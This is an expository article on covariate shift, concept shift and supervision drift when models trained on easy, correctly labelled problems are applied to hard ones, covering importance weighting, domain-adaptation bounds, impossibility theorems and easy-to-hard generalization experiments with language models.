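# Covariate shift and concept shift when supervision moves from easy problems to hard ones

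## Problem difficulty, labels and two kinds of shift

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that carry labels. A label records the answer somebody gave to a problem, such as "right" or "wrong", or "tumor" or "no tumor". The person or weaker model that gives the labels is the supervisor, and the model that trains on them is the student. This works well as long as the supervisor knows the answers. A schoolteacher grades nearly all algebra homework correctly, and a student model can learn algebra from those grades. The same teacher could also grade a forty-page proof in number theory, but the grade would be unreliable, and the student may already be better at such proofs than the teacher.

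A developer who wants a model for research mathematics can label only homework problems and hope that what the student model learns carries over to research proofs. Alternatively, the teacher can grade the proofs too, with some mistakes, and the student can train on those grades. Statisticians have studied situations like these for more than two decades as distribution shift, or dataset shift. The term covers every case where the data in training and the data in use follow different distributions. The guarantees statisticians can give depend on which part of the data changes as the problems get harder.

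### What can change with difficulty

We write x for a problem and f(x) for its correct answer. The true rule f has a value for every problem, easy or hard, even if nobody knows it. We write g for the supervisor's rule, so g(x) is the label the supervisor would give to x. This rule can be partly random, since a tired teacher may mark the same proof differently on different days. The reliability of the label is the probability that g(x) equals f(x).

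Going from homework to research changes the mix of problems and may also change the true labelling rule. A school marking scheme rewards correct steps, while a journal referee also asks whether the result is new, so "a good answer" arguably means something different at the two levels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives a simpler case, in which raising the score cutoff for a positive label changes the labels of some items but not the items themselves. Since f covers all problems, we can always define it to apply one standard to easy problems and another to hard ones. The practical question is then whether a student that has learned f on easy problems has learned anything about f on hard ones.

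Finally, the gap between f and g can widen while f stays fixed. For example, a proof's validity doesn't change, but the teacher may no longer be able to judge it. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) introduces the term "supervision drift" for a change between contexts in how imperfect labels relate to the inputs. The paper distinguishes this from the older idea of concept drift, in which the labels are treated as the truth and the truth changes over time. The newest labels are the ones to trust if customers' tastes have changed, but the ones to doubt if the problems have become too hard for the supervisor.

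### The shifts in symbols

Let P be the distribution of problems x and labels y in training, and let Q be the distribution of problems in use and their correct labels. Each factors into the probability of a problem and the probability of a label given that problem: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and likewise for Q.

Covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input) means that the mix of problems changes and the labeling does not:

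P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x).

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) uses microscope images of cells from several hospitals. Stains and lighting vary between hospitals, so the images vary, but whether a cell is cancerous does not depend on which hospital photographed it. Covariate shift can still lower accuracy. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two clusters of training points, centered at −1.5 and 1.5 on a line. In use, the right-hand cluster is centered at 0.5. The probability of each label at each point is unchanged, but the boundary a classifier learned from the training data is no longer the best one.

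Concept shift means that the chance of a label given the problem differs between the training labels and the labels that count:

P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x).

When a fallible supervisor provides the labels, P(y | x) is the probability that g(x) = y, while Q(y | x) assigns probability 1 to f(x). Every problem on which the supervisor sometimes errs therefore adds to the concept shift. This broad definition places no limit on the errors, so it includes a supervisor whose labels are unrelated to the truth. No method could learn f from such labels alone.

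Posterior drift is concept shift with a condition attached. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, consider yes/no labels and write η_P(x) and η_Q(x) for the probability of a "yes" at x in the two distributions. They let the two probabilities differ, keep the mix of problems essentially the same, and require that

(η_P(x) − 1/2)(η_Q(x) − 1/2) ≥ 0 for every x.

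Both probabilities must lie on the same side of one half. If the correct answer is "yes", the supervisor can give it only 55 percent of the time, but cannot answer "no" more often than "yes". The motivating case is crowdsourcing, where many hurried workers and a few experts answer the same questions, and the workers can reasonably be assumed to do no worse than guessing. It is less clear that a schoolteacher judging a research proof would do no worse than guessing.

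Papers define these terms differently. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use a broad definition that counts any change in P(x, y) as concept drift, which makes covariate shift one type of it, also called "virtual drift". *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) likewise equates a concept with the whole joint distribution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use a narrower definition. In problems where the input determines the label, they reserve concept shift for cases where P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not. González and colleagues also hold P(x) fixed. Robey and colleagues use an intermediate definition, in which concept shift is a change in P(y | x), whether or not P(x) changes. The use of "posterior drift" also varies, and some authors apply it to any change in P(y | x), with or without a condition.

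The middle sense of concept shift suits supervision best, because a move from easy problems to hard ones always changes the mix of problems and often changes the reliability of the labels too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where both change because they considered it "impossible to solve" at the time, and González and colleagues leave it out as essentially unlearnable. This difficulty is why conditions like the one Cai and Wei impose are of interest.

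*Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) studies a linear model whose training labels are a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights β, plus noise. At test time, the correct weights are β′. Let κ be the length of β′ divided by the length of β, and θ the angle between them. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a learner with no data predicts zero everywhere and has error κ²‖β‖², while a learner with unlimited data recovers β exactly and has error (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖². The second error is smaller only if κ cos θ > 1/2. With the regularization tuned to the training distribution, error moves steadily from the first value to the second as data accumulate, so below that threshold every additional label makes the learner worse. If β is the supervisor's rule and β′ is the true rule, and the two have equal length, this happens when the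 angle between them is more than 60 degrees.

### Difficult for whom?

So far, "easy" and "hard" have meant easy and hard for a schoolteacher, but a language model may order the same problems quite differently. A table in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows that some earlier experiments considered difficulty for humans, others considered difficulty for language models, and the rest used a mixture. The paper mentions counting as a task that people find easy and models can get wrong. Across its datasets, human measures of difficulty mostly tracked the models' difficulty poorly.

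The usual way to put problems and answerers on one scale comes from educational testing. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each answerer an ability and each problem a difficulty, and sets

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Suppose a problem has difficulty 3, the supervisor has ability 1 and the student has ability 4. The supervisor's chance is 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, and the student's is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, so the same problem is hard for the supervisor and fairly easy for the student. To estimate abilities and difficulties, a researcher collects many answerers' results on many problems and finds the values that best fit them. Kordi and colleagues did this with the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each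 of six datasets.

The formula assumes that the same problems are hard for every answerer and that only overall ability varies. That is doubtful when the answerers are a teacher and a neural network. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes the assumption by also giving each model and each question a position in a shared space and letting the distance between them affect the chance of success. A model can then do badly on a question that weaker models get right. Problems that are hard for the supervisor may therefore be easy for the student, which would help supervision, but problems chosen because people label them reliably may not be easy for the student.

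### Two training set-ups

In one set-up, the developer labels only problems that are easy for the supervisor, trains the student on those, and then uses it on hard ones. The supervisor still has a rule for the hard problems, in the sense that they would give each one some label if asked, but the developer doesn't collect those labels. If the easy labels are correct and f is the labeling rule for both easy and hard problems, this is an extreme form of covariate shift, because the problems in training and the problems in use don't overlap.

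The lack of overlap causes a difficulty of its own. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, start from an earlier bound for yes/no problems, which adds up the costs of the two shifts. With f_P and f_Q for the labeling rules in training and in use, it reads roughly:

error in use ≤ error in training + distance between P(x) and Q(x) + average of |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|.

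One may average over the training problems or the problems in use, whichever gives the smaller value. But if no hard problem ever occurs in training, the training distribution does not determine f_P on hard problems, so the last term can take any value. Correct labels on easy problems fit the true rule and the supervisor's rule equally well, and no amount of such data can determine which rule the student should extend to hard problems.

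Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing training problems with nearby deployment problems and averaging the difference between the labels within pairs. They choose the pairing that minimizes total distance plus an entropy term that makes the pairing unique. This measure is well defined even when the training and deployment problems don't overlap, and a researcher can estimate it with some labels from both sides. But because it compares different problems, it counts it as concept shift when two neighboring mathematics questions have opposite correct answers, even under a single f.

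In the other set-up, the supervisor labels the hard problems too, and the student trains on those labels. The hope is for weak-to-strong generalization, in which the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experimental version in 2023, with a small model in the role of the human and a large model in the role of the more capable system. In the procedure that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes, researchers train the small model on correct labels, have it label a second set of problems, and then train the large model on those labels. The paper also reports experiments in which the two sets of problems differ. When the small model trained on ordinary photographs and the large model trained on corrupted versions of them, the large model ended up less accurate than the small one on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

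Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) describe this set-up statistically in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They write Y for the gold-standard answer and Y′ for the weaker model's label, and the learner sees only Y′ on the target task. This is close to the distinction between f and g, except that the student also has its own rule from earlier training. Posterior drift in their model is the difference between that rule and the target rule. The weak labels are distinct from both rules and are also biased. An earlier paper, *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), argues that without any correct labels on the target task, the problem is intractable unless some structure relates the student's starting rule to the target rule.

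### Three hundred questions

An invented example helps show the difference between kinds of error. A supervisor labels 300 yes/no questions, of which 100 are easy for it, 100 medium and 100 hard. It labels 98 of the easy questions correctly, 80 of the medium ones and 40 of the hard ones. A student trained only on the easy questions therefore gets 98 correct labels out of 100, while a student trained on all the questions gets 218 out of 300.

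The two errors on easy questions are random slips. The errors on medium questions are also random. The supervisor labels each medium question correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, so it gets 80 right on average.

The supervisor's errors on the hard questions come from a false rule. Suppose each question asks whether an infinite series has a finite sum, and the supervisor believes that it does whenever its terms shrink toward zero. This is false, since the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shrink toward zero but the sum grows without limit. In all 100 series the terms shrink toward zero, so the supervisor always answers yes. Only 40 of the series have a finite sum, so the supervisor gets 40 answers right, while tossing a coin would get about 50 right. Because the supervisor applies the rule consistently, it makes the same 60 errors every time the questions are asked.

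We could instead collect five labels for each question, from the same supervisor or from colleagues who share the misconception, and keep the majority answer. On a medium question the majority is correct if at least three of the five labels are. The chance of exactly three correct labels is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048, of exactly four 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096, and of all five 0.8⁵ = 0.3277. These sum to 0.942, so medium accuracy rises from 80 to about 94 percent, and more labels would raise it further. On a hard question all five labels agree, so the majority answer is the same as the single label.

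| Questions | Correct with one label | Source of the errors | Correct with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | occasional slips | nearly 100 |
| Medium | 80 | independent, probability 0.2 each time | about 94 |
| Hard | 40 | one misconception, the same each time | 40 |

Cai and Wei's condition holds on every medium question, because the supervisor leans toward the correct answer on each, but it fails on sixty of the hard ones. The Rasch formula does not distinguish an answerer with a fixed misconception from one who guesses afresh each time, since it can assign both the same 0.40 chance of success. If the errors on hard questions were independent, a majority of five would be right only about 32 percent of the time, but the labels would disagree often enough to give a warning. With the misconception, the labels on the hard questions are unanimous.

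## The view that the correct answer follows one rule at every difficulty

A proof is valid if each of its steps follows from the axioms or earlier steps. This definition doesn't depend on the proof's length or the reader's skill, so a proof that only three people in the world can follow is valid in the same sense as one from a school textbook. The schoolteacher's grade therefore has no effect on whether the forty-page proof in number theory is valid.

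The main argument for treating the move from easy problems to hard ones as covariate shift is that one rule f gives the correct answer at every difficulty. If so, a student that has learned f from correctly labeled easy problems can apply it to the hard ones. The supervisor's mistakes on hard problems don't affect the student, because it never trains on them.

Many questions outside mathematics have the same form. Whether a program leaks passwords or a drug lowers mortality doesn't depend on how clever the person asking is. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that is trained on current users' mail and then has to work for a new user. The new user gets different mail, but people mostly agree on what spam is. The paper also mentions parts of speech, which stay largely the same across kinds of documents.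 The argument is weaker for questions of quality, such as whether an essay is good, because the standard may change with the level of difficulty.

### Proof checkers

In formal mathematics, supervision can be as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs as code. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. A longer proof takes more time to check, but the rules are the same.

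In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude began work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. It uses three standard axioms, and two independent external programs checked it.

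For proofs in Lean, then, g(x) = f(x) at any difficulty. A developer with such a checker can also train the student directly on hard problems, using the kernel's acceptance or rejection of each proposed proof as the label. The student then doesn't have to generalize from easy problems. So proof checkers are good evidence that validity follows one rule at every difficulty, but not that a student can learn this rule from easy cases alone.

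The kernel also leaves people to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended, since it establishes only that the code proves that statement. With Fermat's Last Theorem there is little room for error, because the statement fits on one line. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, requires more care. The official prize problem accepts any of four statements, and two of them allow a smooth outside force on the fluid, as the newsletter The Rundown AI explains. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identifies these two, C and D, as the ones that OpenAI established. A reader could therefore accept every line of the proof and still not have an answer for a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI published its Lean files, so specialists can compare the formal statements with the official ones, but this takes human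 judgment and can be hard.

### Reweighting the training problems

Most questions have no checker, so the developer depends on labels from people. Suppose the training set consists mostly of easy problems but includes some harder ones with correct labels. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how bad each of the student's answers is. The easy problems dominate this average because there are so many of them. Statisticians correct for this with importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

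Let p_easy(x) be the probability of problem x in the mostly easy training set and p_hard(x) its probability in use. Let L(x) be the student's expected loss on problem x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in training and in use, because the chance of each label given x is the same. Therefore

average loss in use = Σ p_hard(x) L(x) = Σ p_easy(x) × [p_hard(x) / p_easy(x)] × L(x).

The right-hand side is an average over training problems, with each loss multiplied by the weight p_hard(x)/p_easy(x). The developer can compute this average on the training set without any labels from the problems in use. The result is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed student, its average over random training sets equals the loss in use. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) states that this holds if the developer knows the ratio. Usually the developer has to estimate it from unlabeled problems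 of both kinds. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with the case in which the ratio has no upper limit.

Take a training set that is 90 percent easy and 10 percent medium, and a test that is half easy and half medium. Each easy problem gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each medium problem a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose a student errs on 2 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of medium ones. Its unweighted error in training is

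0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8 percent,

but its error on the test is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 16 percent.

With the weights, the training set gives the right figure:

0.9 × 0.56 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.30 ≈ 16 percent.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Half of the total weight is on a tenth of the examples, so a few unusual medium problems can change the result a lot. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. When the weights average 1, it equals the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 360. If only 1 percent of the training problems were medium, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about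 40.

The average squared weight also matters in the general theory. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove guarantees for unbounded weights, provided this average is finite. A developer can also accept some bias to reduce noise. The survey describes a method for this, also from Shimodaira, that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 0.75 and 2.24, and the 1,000 examples are equivalent to 800 unweighted ones. But medium problems then carry only a quarter of the total weight, although they make up half of the test. The survey also describes how to use the weights in cross-validation, where a developer compares several students on held-out training problems. Without the weights, this comparison favors students that do well on easy problems.

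Weighting makes little difference to what the student learns if the student can represent f exactly and has plenty of data of both kinds, because it can then fit the easy and medium problems at once. Weighting matters when no rule available to the student fits both. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme case. Problems are points between 0 and 1, and the student can only choose a cutoff, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. In one version, the correct answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. The training problems are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but all the problems in use lie above 0.9. Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7, which gives wrong answers on only 10 percent of the training problems but on every problem in use. With weights, only the training problems above 0.9 count, so the student moves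 the cutoff to 1 and makes no errors in use.

In *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) try to avoid very large weights by weighting both the training and the test samples. They prove bounds with a larger effective sample size than ordinary reweighting has. But if the training set contains no problems of a kind the student will meet in use, p_easy(x) is zero for those problems and the ratio is undefined, so importance weighting gives no information about how the student will do on them.

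### A bound on the error in use

A developer who trains only on easy problems is in exactly this position and needs a guarantee that does not depend on overlap. The best-known one comes from *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers yes/no questions. Let H be the set of all rules that the student could learn. Then for every rule h in H,

error in use ≤ error in training + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

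Training error is the share of training problems on which h disagrees with the label. When those problems are easy and carefully labeled, a developer can measure this error and make it small.

The term d_HΔH is the HΔH-divergence, which measures how different the two sets of problems look to a student with these rules. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of the training problems and some fraction of the problems in use. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. If two rules disagree on 1 percent of easy problems and 40 percent of hard ones, half the divergence is at least 0.39. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a developer can estimate the divergence from unlabeled problems. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, explain that the estimate amounts to training a classifier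 to tell the two sets of problems apart. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger divergence.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total of training error and error in use that any single rule in H achieves. It is small if some rule in H does well on both easy and hard problems. If every rule that fits the easy problems fails on the hard ones, λ is large, and training on easy problems cannot be expected to help.

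The proof is short. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. The error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the share of problems in use on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most the share of training problems on which they disagree, plus half the divergence.
3. The share of training problems on which they disagree is at most the training error of h plus the training error of h*.

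Adding these up gives the training error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

The full theorem also allows for sampling error in the estimate of the divergence. With m unlabeled problems of each kind, it adds

4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of problems that the rules in H can label in every possible combination. The cutoff rules have d = 1, and with 10,000 problems of each kind and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.19. For a large neural network, d is far larger and the term is usually too big to be useful.

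A fixed true rule helps with only part of this bound. If the labels are correct and H contains f, then λ is zero, because f makes no errors on either set. But if the student cannot represent f, λ can be large even though f never changes, because the student may have no single rule that fits both sets well. Redko and colleagues point out that estimating λ requires at least some labels from the problems in use. The developer lacks those labels for hard problems, and so cannot check which case applies.

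A large neural network can represent very many rules, so we can reasonably hope that one of them is close to f and λ is small. But a larger H also increases the divergence, because it contains more pairs of rules that agree on easy problems and disagree on hard ones. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two mixed sets of points. A linear classifier fails to separate them, while a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the divergence between the sets depends on which rules the student can use.

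This can go wrong with the infinite series from the 300 questions. Suppose the easy problems are all geometric series, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … or 1 + 2 + 4 + …. A geometric series has a finite sum exactly when its terms shrink toward zero. The supervisor falsely believes that shrinking toward zero is enough to give any series a finite sum. This belief gives the correct answer to every easy problem but the wrong answer to sixty of the hundred hard ones.

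Suppose that H contains both the true rule and the false belief. Both have zero training error, and λ is zero because the true rule is in H. But the two agree on every easy problem and disagree on 60 percent of the hard ones, so half the divergence is at least 0.6. The bound therefore allows 60 percent error on the hard problems. A student that learns the false belief has exactly that error, even though all its training labels were correct and the rule for a correct answer never changed.

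### Two impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that a better learning method cannot, in general, avoid this failure by using the fact that f is fixed and a sample of unlabeled hard problems. The paper considers every method that learns from labeled training problems and unlabeled problems from use, and it compares three conditions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. The bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning. Covariate shift cannot replace either of them. When covariate shift is assumed in place of one of them, then for any method and any sample sizes there is a true rule for which the method's error in use is at least one half, with probability at least one half.

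The proof for covariate shift with a small divergence uses interleaved points. Imagine the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000, with the odd numbers as training problems and the even numbers as problems in use. The student again chooses a cutoff. Any two cutoffs disagree on the numbers between them, and any such range contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even numbers. Half the divergence is therefore at most 0.001. Every training label is "no". Consider two candidates for the true rule:

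- f₁ answers "no" to odd numbers and "yes" to even ones;
- f₂ answers "no" to all numbers.

Both f₁ and f₂ agree with all the training labels, and covariate shift holds for both, since each is a single rule for all numbers. The unlabeled even numbers are also the same in both cases, so a learning method cannot tell f₁ and f₂ apart. Its error rates on the even numbers under f₁ and f₂ add up to 1 whatever answers it gives, so at least one of them is one half or more. If f₁ is the true rule, λ is about 1, because no cutoff can answer "no" to the odd numbers and "yes" to the even ones.

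The proof for covariate shift with a small λ again uses the points between 0 and 1, where the student did well by moving its cutoff from 0.7 to 1. Above 0.9, the training problems now alternate with the problems in use. The training labels are the same as before, so those above 0.9 are all "yes". The training data would be identical whether the true rule answered "yes" or "no" to all the problems in use.

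If the answer in use is "yes", a cutoff of 1 is right on every problem in use and wrong on 20 percent of the training problems. If the answer is "no", a cutoff of 0.7 is right on every problem in use and wrong on 10 percent of the training problems. So λ is at most 0.2 in both cases, and narrowing the intervals brings it arbitrarily close to zero. But the divergence stays large, because all the problems in use lie in a small part of the range.

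This construction also shows the risk in reweighting. The exact ratio p_hard(x)/p_easy(x) can't be used because no point occurs in both sets. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider a looser method, which weights the training problems so that each interval's share of the total weight is about the same as its share of the problems in use. This moves the cutoff to 1. If the answers above 0.9 are "yes", the reweighted student makes no errors in use, while the unweighted student, with its cutoff at 0.7, gets everything wrong. If the answers are "no", the results are reversed. The developer has to choose a method before seeing any labels that would show which is better.

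Many definitions of covariate shift require that every problem in use could also occur in training. These examples don't meet that requirement, but they would if each missing point had a tiny probability in training, and little else would change. A training set of ordinary size would still contain almost none of those points. A method could learn the answers with enough data, but it might have to see nearly every point. Ben-David and Urner prove a related result in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. Even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate, and with a true rule from a small known class, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible problems grows. They also describe settings where most of these examples can be unlabeled problems from use, which are cheaper. The set of possible mathematics problems is enormous, so being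 able to use unlabeled problems does little to help a developer with no hard examples.

A better objection is that the theorems concern the worst possible true rule. Nobody expects proofs to alternate between valid and invalid as difficulty increases, and a student that has read a great deal of mathematics does not choose among rules blindly. Cai and Wei similarly criticize divergence bounds, which apply to any two distributions and so do not suit cases where more is known about their structure. The objection is right, but it implies that a fixed true rule is not enough. Some further property of the rule or the student has to make the correct extension more likely than the false one, and the developer has to give a reason to believe that this property holds.

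One such property is that problems close to each other have the same answer. Redko and colleagues describe a version in which the label never changes within a set distance of any problem. This is plausible for photographs, where a small change in brightness does not change whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. It often fails in mathematics. The formulas 1/n and 1/n² differ only in an exponent, but the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has one.

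Correct labels on some hard problems are another way out, because the impossibility theorems apply only to learners that have none. Ben-David and colleagues analyze a student that minimizes

α × (error on labeled problems from use) + (1 − α) × (error on the original training problems),

and they derive the value of α that gives the best bound. In a test on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values did better than using either set alone or weighting all examples equally. Let A be half the divergence plus λ, with an allowance for sampling error. According to the bound, the easy problems stop being useful once the developer has about d/A² labeled hard ones. With d = 100 and A = 0.5, that happens at 400 labeled hard problems. With A = 0.1, the easy problems remain useful until there are 10,000. A developer who can get a few hundred reliable labels on hard problems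 may therefore do better to train on those alone, unless the easy problems are quite similar to the hard ones.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues call covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant" in their setting, because assuming it adds nothing when the divergence and λ are both small and cannot compensate when either is large. If the true rule is the same at every difficulty and the easy labels are correct, covariate shift is a reasonable assumption, but it does not guarantee that a student trained on easy problems will do well on hard ones. That depends on whether the student can represent a rule that works at both levels, and on whether the rules that fit the easy problems also agree on the hard ones. Both conditions depend on the student and the choice of problems as well as on the true rule, which is why experiments with easy training data matter.

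## Results of training on easy, correctly labeled problems

To test whether labels on easy problems are enough, researchers need hard problems with known answers so that they can score a model's answers. They use exam questions, puzzles and programming tasks. In the usual design, one copy of a model trains on easy problems and another on the same number of hard ones. Both then answer new hard problems. The labels are correct throughout, so a difference between the copies reflects the difficulty of the training problems.

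### From third grade to college

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) made this comparison mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open language model from Meta. Their four datasets were science questions for grades 3 to 8 (ARC), high-school and college questions in science and mathematics (part of MMLU), yes/no trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and grade-school math word problems (GSM8K). They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller language models predicted the answer.

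The students saw very little training data. Some got eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and others trained on 160 examples. Hase and colleagues then calculated the "supervision gap recovered" on hard problems:

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy untrained) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy untrained).

This share resembles the performance gap recovered, except that the baseline is the untrained student, not the supervisor. If the untrained student gets 50 percent of the hard problems right, the easy-trained one 58 percent and the hard-trained one 60 percent, the share is 80 percent. In the experiments it was usually between 70 and 100 percent. It was lower when the training problems were much easier than the test problems. On college questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

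Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, when it learned from a huge amount of text. That text includes many hard problems, so the model starts with more relevant knowledge than the learners in the impossibility theorems. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the text also includes some of the test questions with their answers.

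They also compared spending a fixed budget on easy labels with spending it on hard ones. When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, buying easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard problems more often than not. In another test, hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, and on the MMLU questions easy data was better once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since people with or studying for a PhD can get as many as 40 percent of some specialized physics problems wrong. But the test varied only how often labels were wrong. A supervisor who applies one false rule to every hard problem, like the one with the infinite series, could do more damage at the same error rate.

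### Producing answers and judging them

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The models being trained got solutions for levels 1 to 3, which counted as easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Sun and colleagues trained both models that produce answers and reward models that score solutions. Each reward model learned from easy problems to judge whether each step was correct, whether the final answer was correct, or both.

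Sun and colleagues then had a model write many solutions to each test problem. They added up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This beat majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, and by more on the hard levels than on the easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5 percent right this way on a test of 500 problems from all levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0 percent for an easy-trained model of that size.

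Reward models also helped with programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 3.3 percent of interview-level problems with one attempt. When a reward model, also trained on introductory problems, chose among 16 attempts, this rose to 10.7 percent. Sun and colleagues say reward models help because judging a solution is easier than producing one. This is plausible in mathematics, because a long solution often consists of steps that also occur in short ones.

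The evidence is weaker when the reward model is used for further training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with human labels only on easy problems, reached 34.0 percent on the whole test, compared with 33.0 percent for the best earlier model, which was trained on problems of all levels. But the training mostly improved accuracy on easy problems, which rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9 to 16.0 percent. The reported accuracies imply about 262 hard problems, so this is a gain of three problems.

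The same caution applies to the models that learned by imitating solutions. With one set of solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.2 percent of the hard problems after easy training and 13.0 percent after hard training. With another set, it solved 14.9 and 15.3 percent. These differences of two problems and one problem are too small to show that easy training was worse, but accuracies this low are also little evidence that it succeeded.

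Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had already tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts, six of them from easy to hard. The models chose the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50 percent. After training on easy pattern-completion puzzles, LLaMA-30B scored 75 percent on much harder ones. However, two of the six shifts, on general instructions and on code, are among the 15 that Clymer and colleagues selected as especially challenging. The reward models often made the same mistakes as a crude method that picks whichever response a language model predicts better. Across all the shifts, LLaMA-30B made the same choice as this method on 70 percent of test examples and the correct choice on 66 percent. A reward model can therefore score well on hard problems without learning the rule its trainers intended.

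### Ten levels of difficulty

Most of these experiments compare two or three levels of difficulty, but Kordi and colleagues used ten. They sorted the questions in each dataset by the Rasch difficulties they had estimated from thousands of language models, then split them into ten equal bins. The datasets were ARC, GSM8K, the level 5 problems from MATH, a harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro), a collection of reasoning tasks (BBH), and questions about long stories such as murder mysteries (MuSR). They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bins and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

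Improvements shrank as the test bin got further in difficulty from the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins but much worse on the harder half. When the difficulty gap was large enough, accuracy could fall below that of the original model. On BBH, models trained on the hardest questions also got worse at easy ones. Larger models were more accurate overall but did not generalize noticeably better across difficulty.

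On ARC, training on any bin made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately well, while the Llama models mostly did not.

A model may fall below its original accuracy for reasons other than learning a wrong rule from easy problems. All seven models already followed instructions well, and further training can disturb that. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions that models had written. Some bins were also small, with about 130 questions in GSM8K and 76 in MuSR. But these issues affect all the bins of a dataset, so they don't easily explain why accuracy declined with distance from the training bin.

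### Human difficulty and model difficulty

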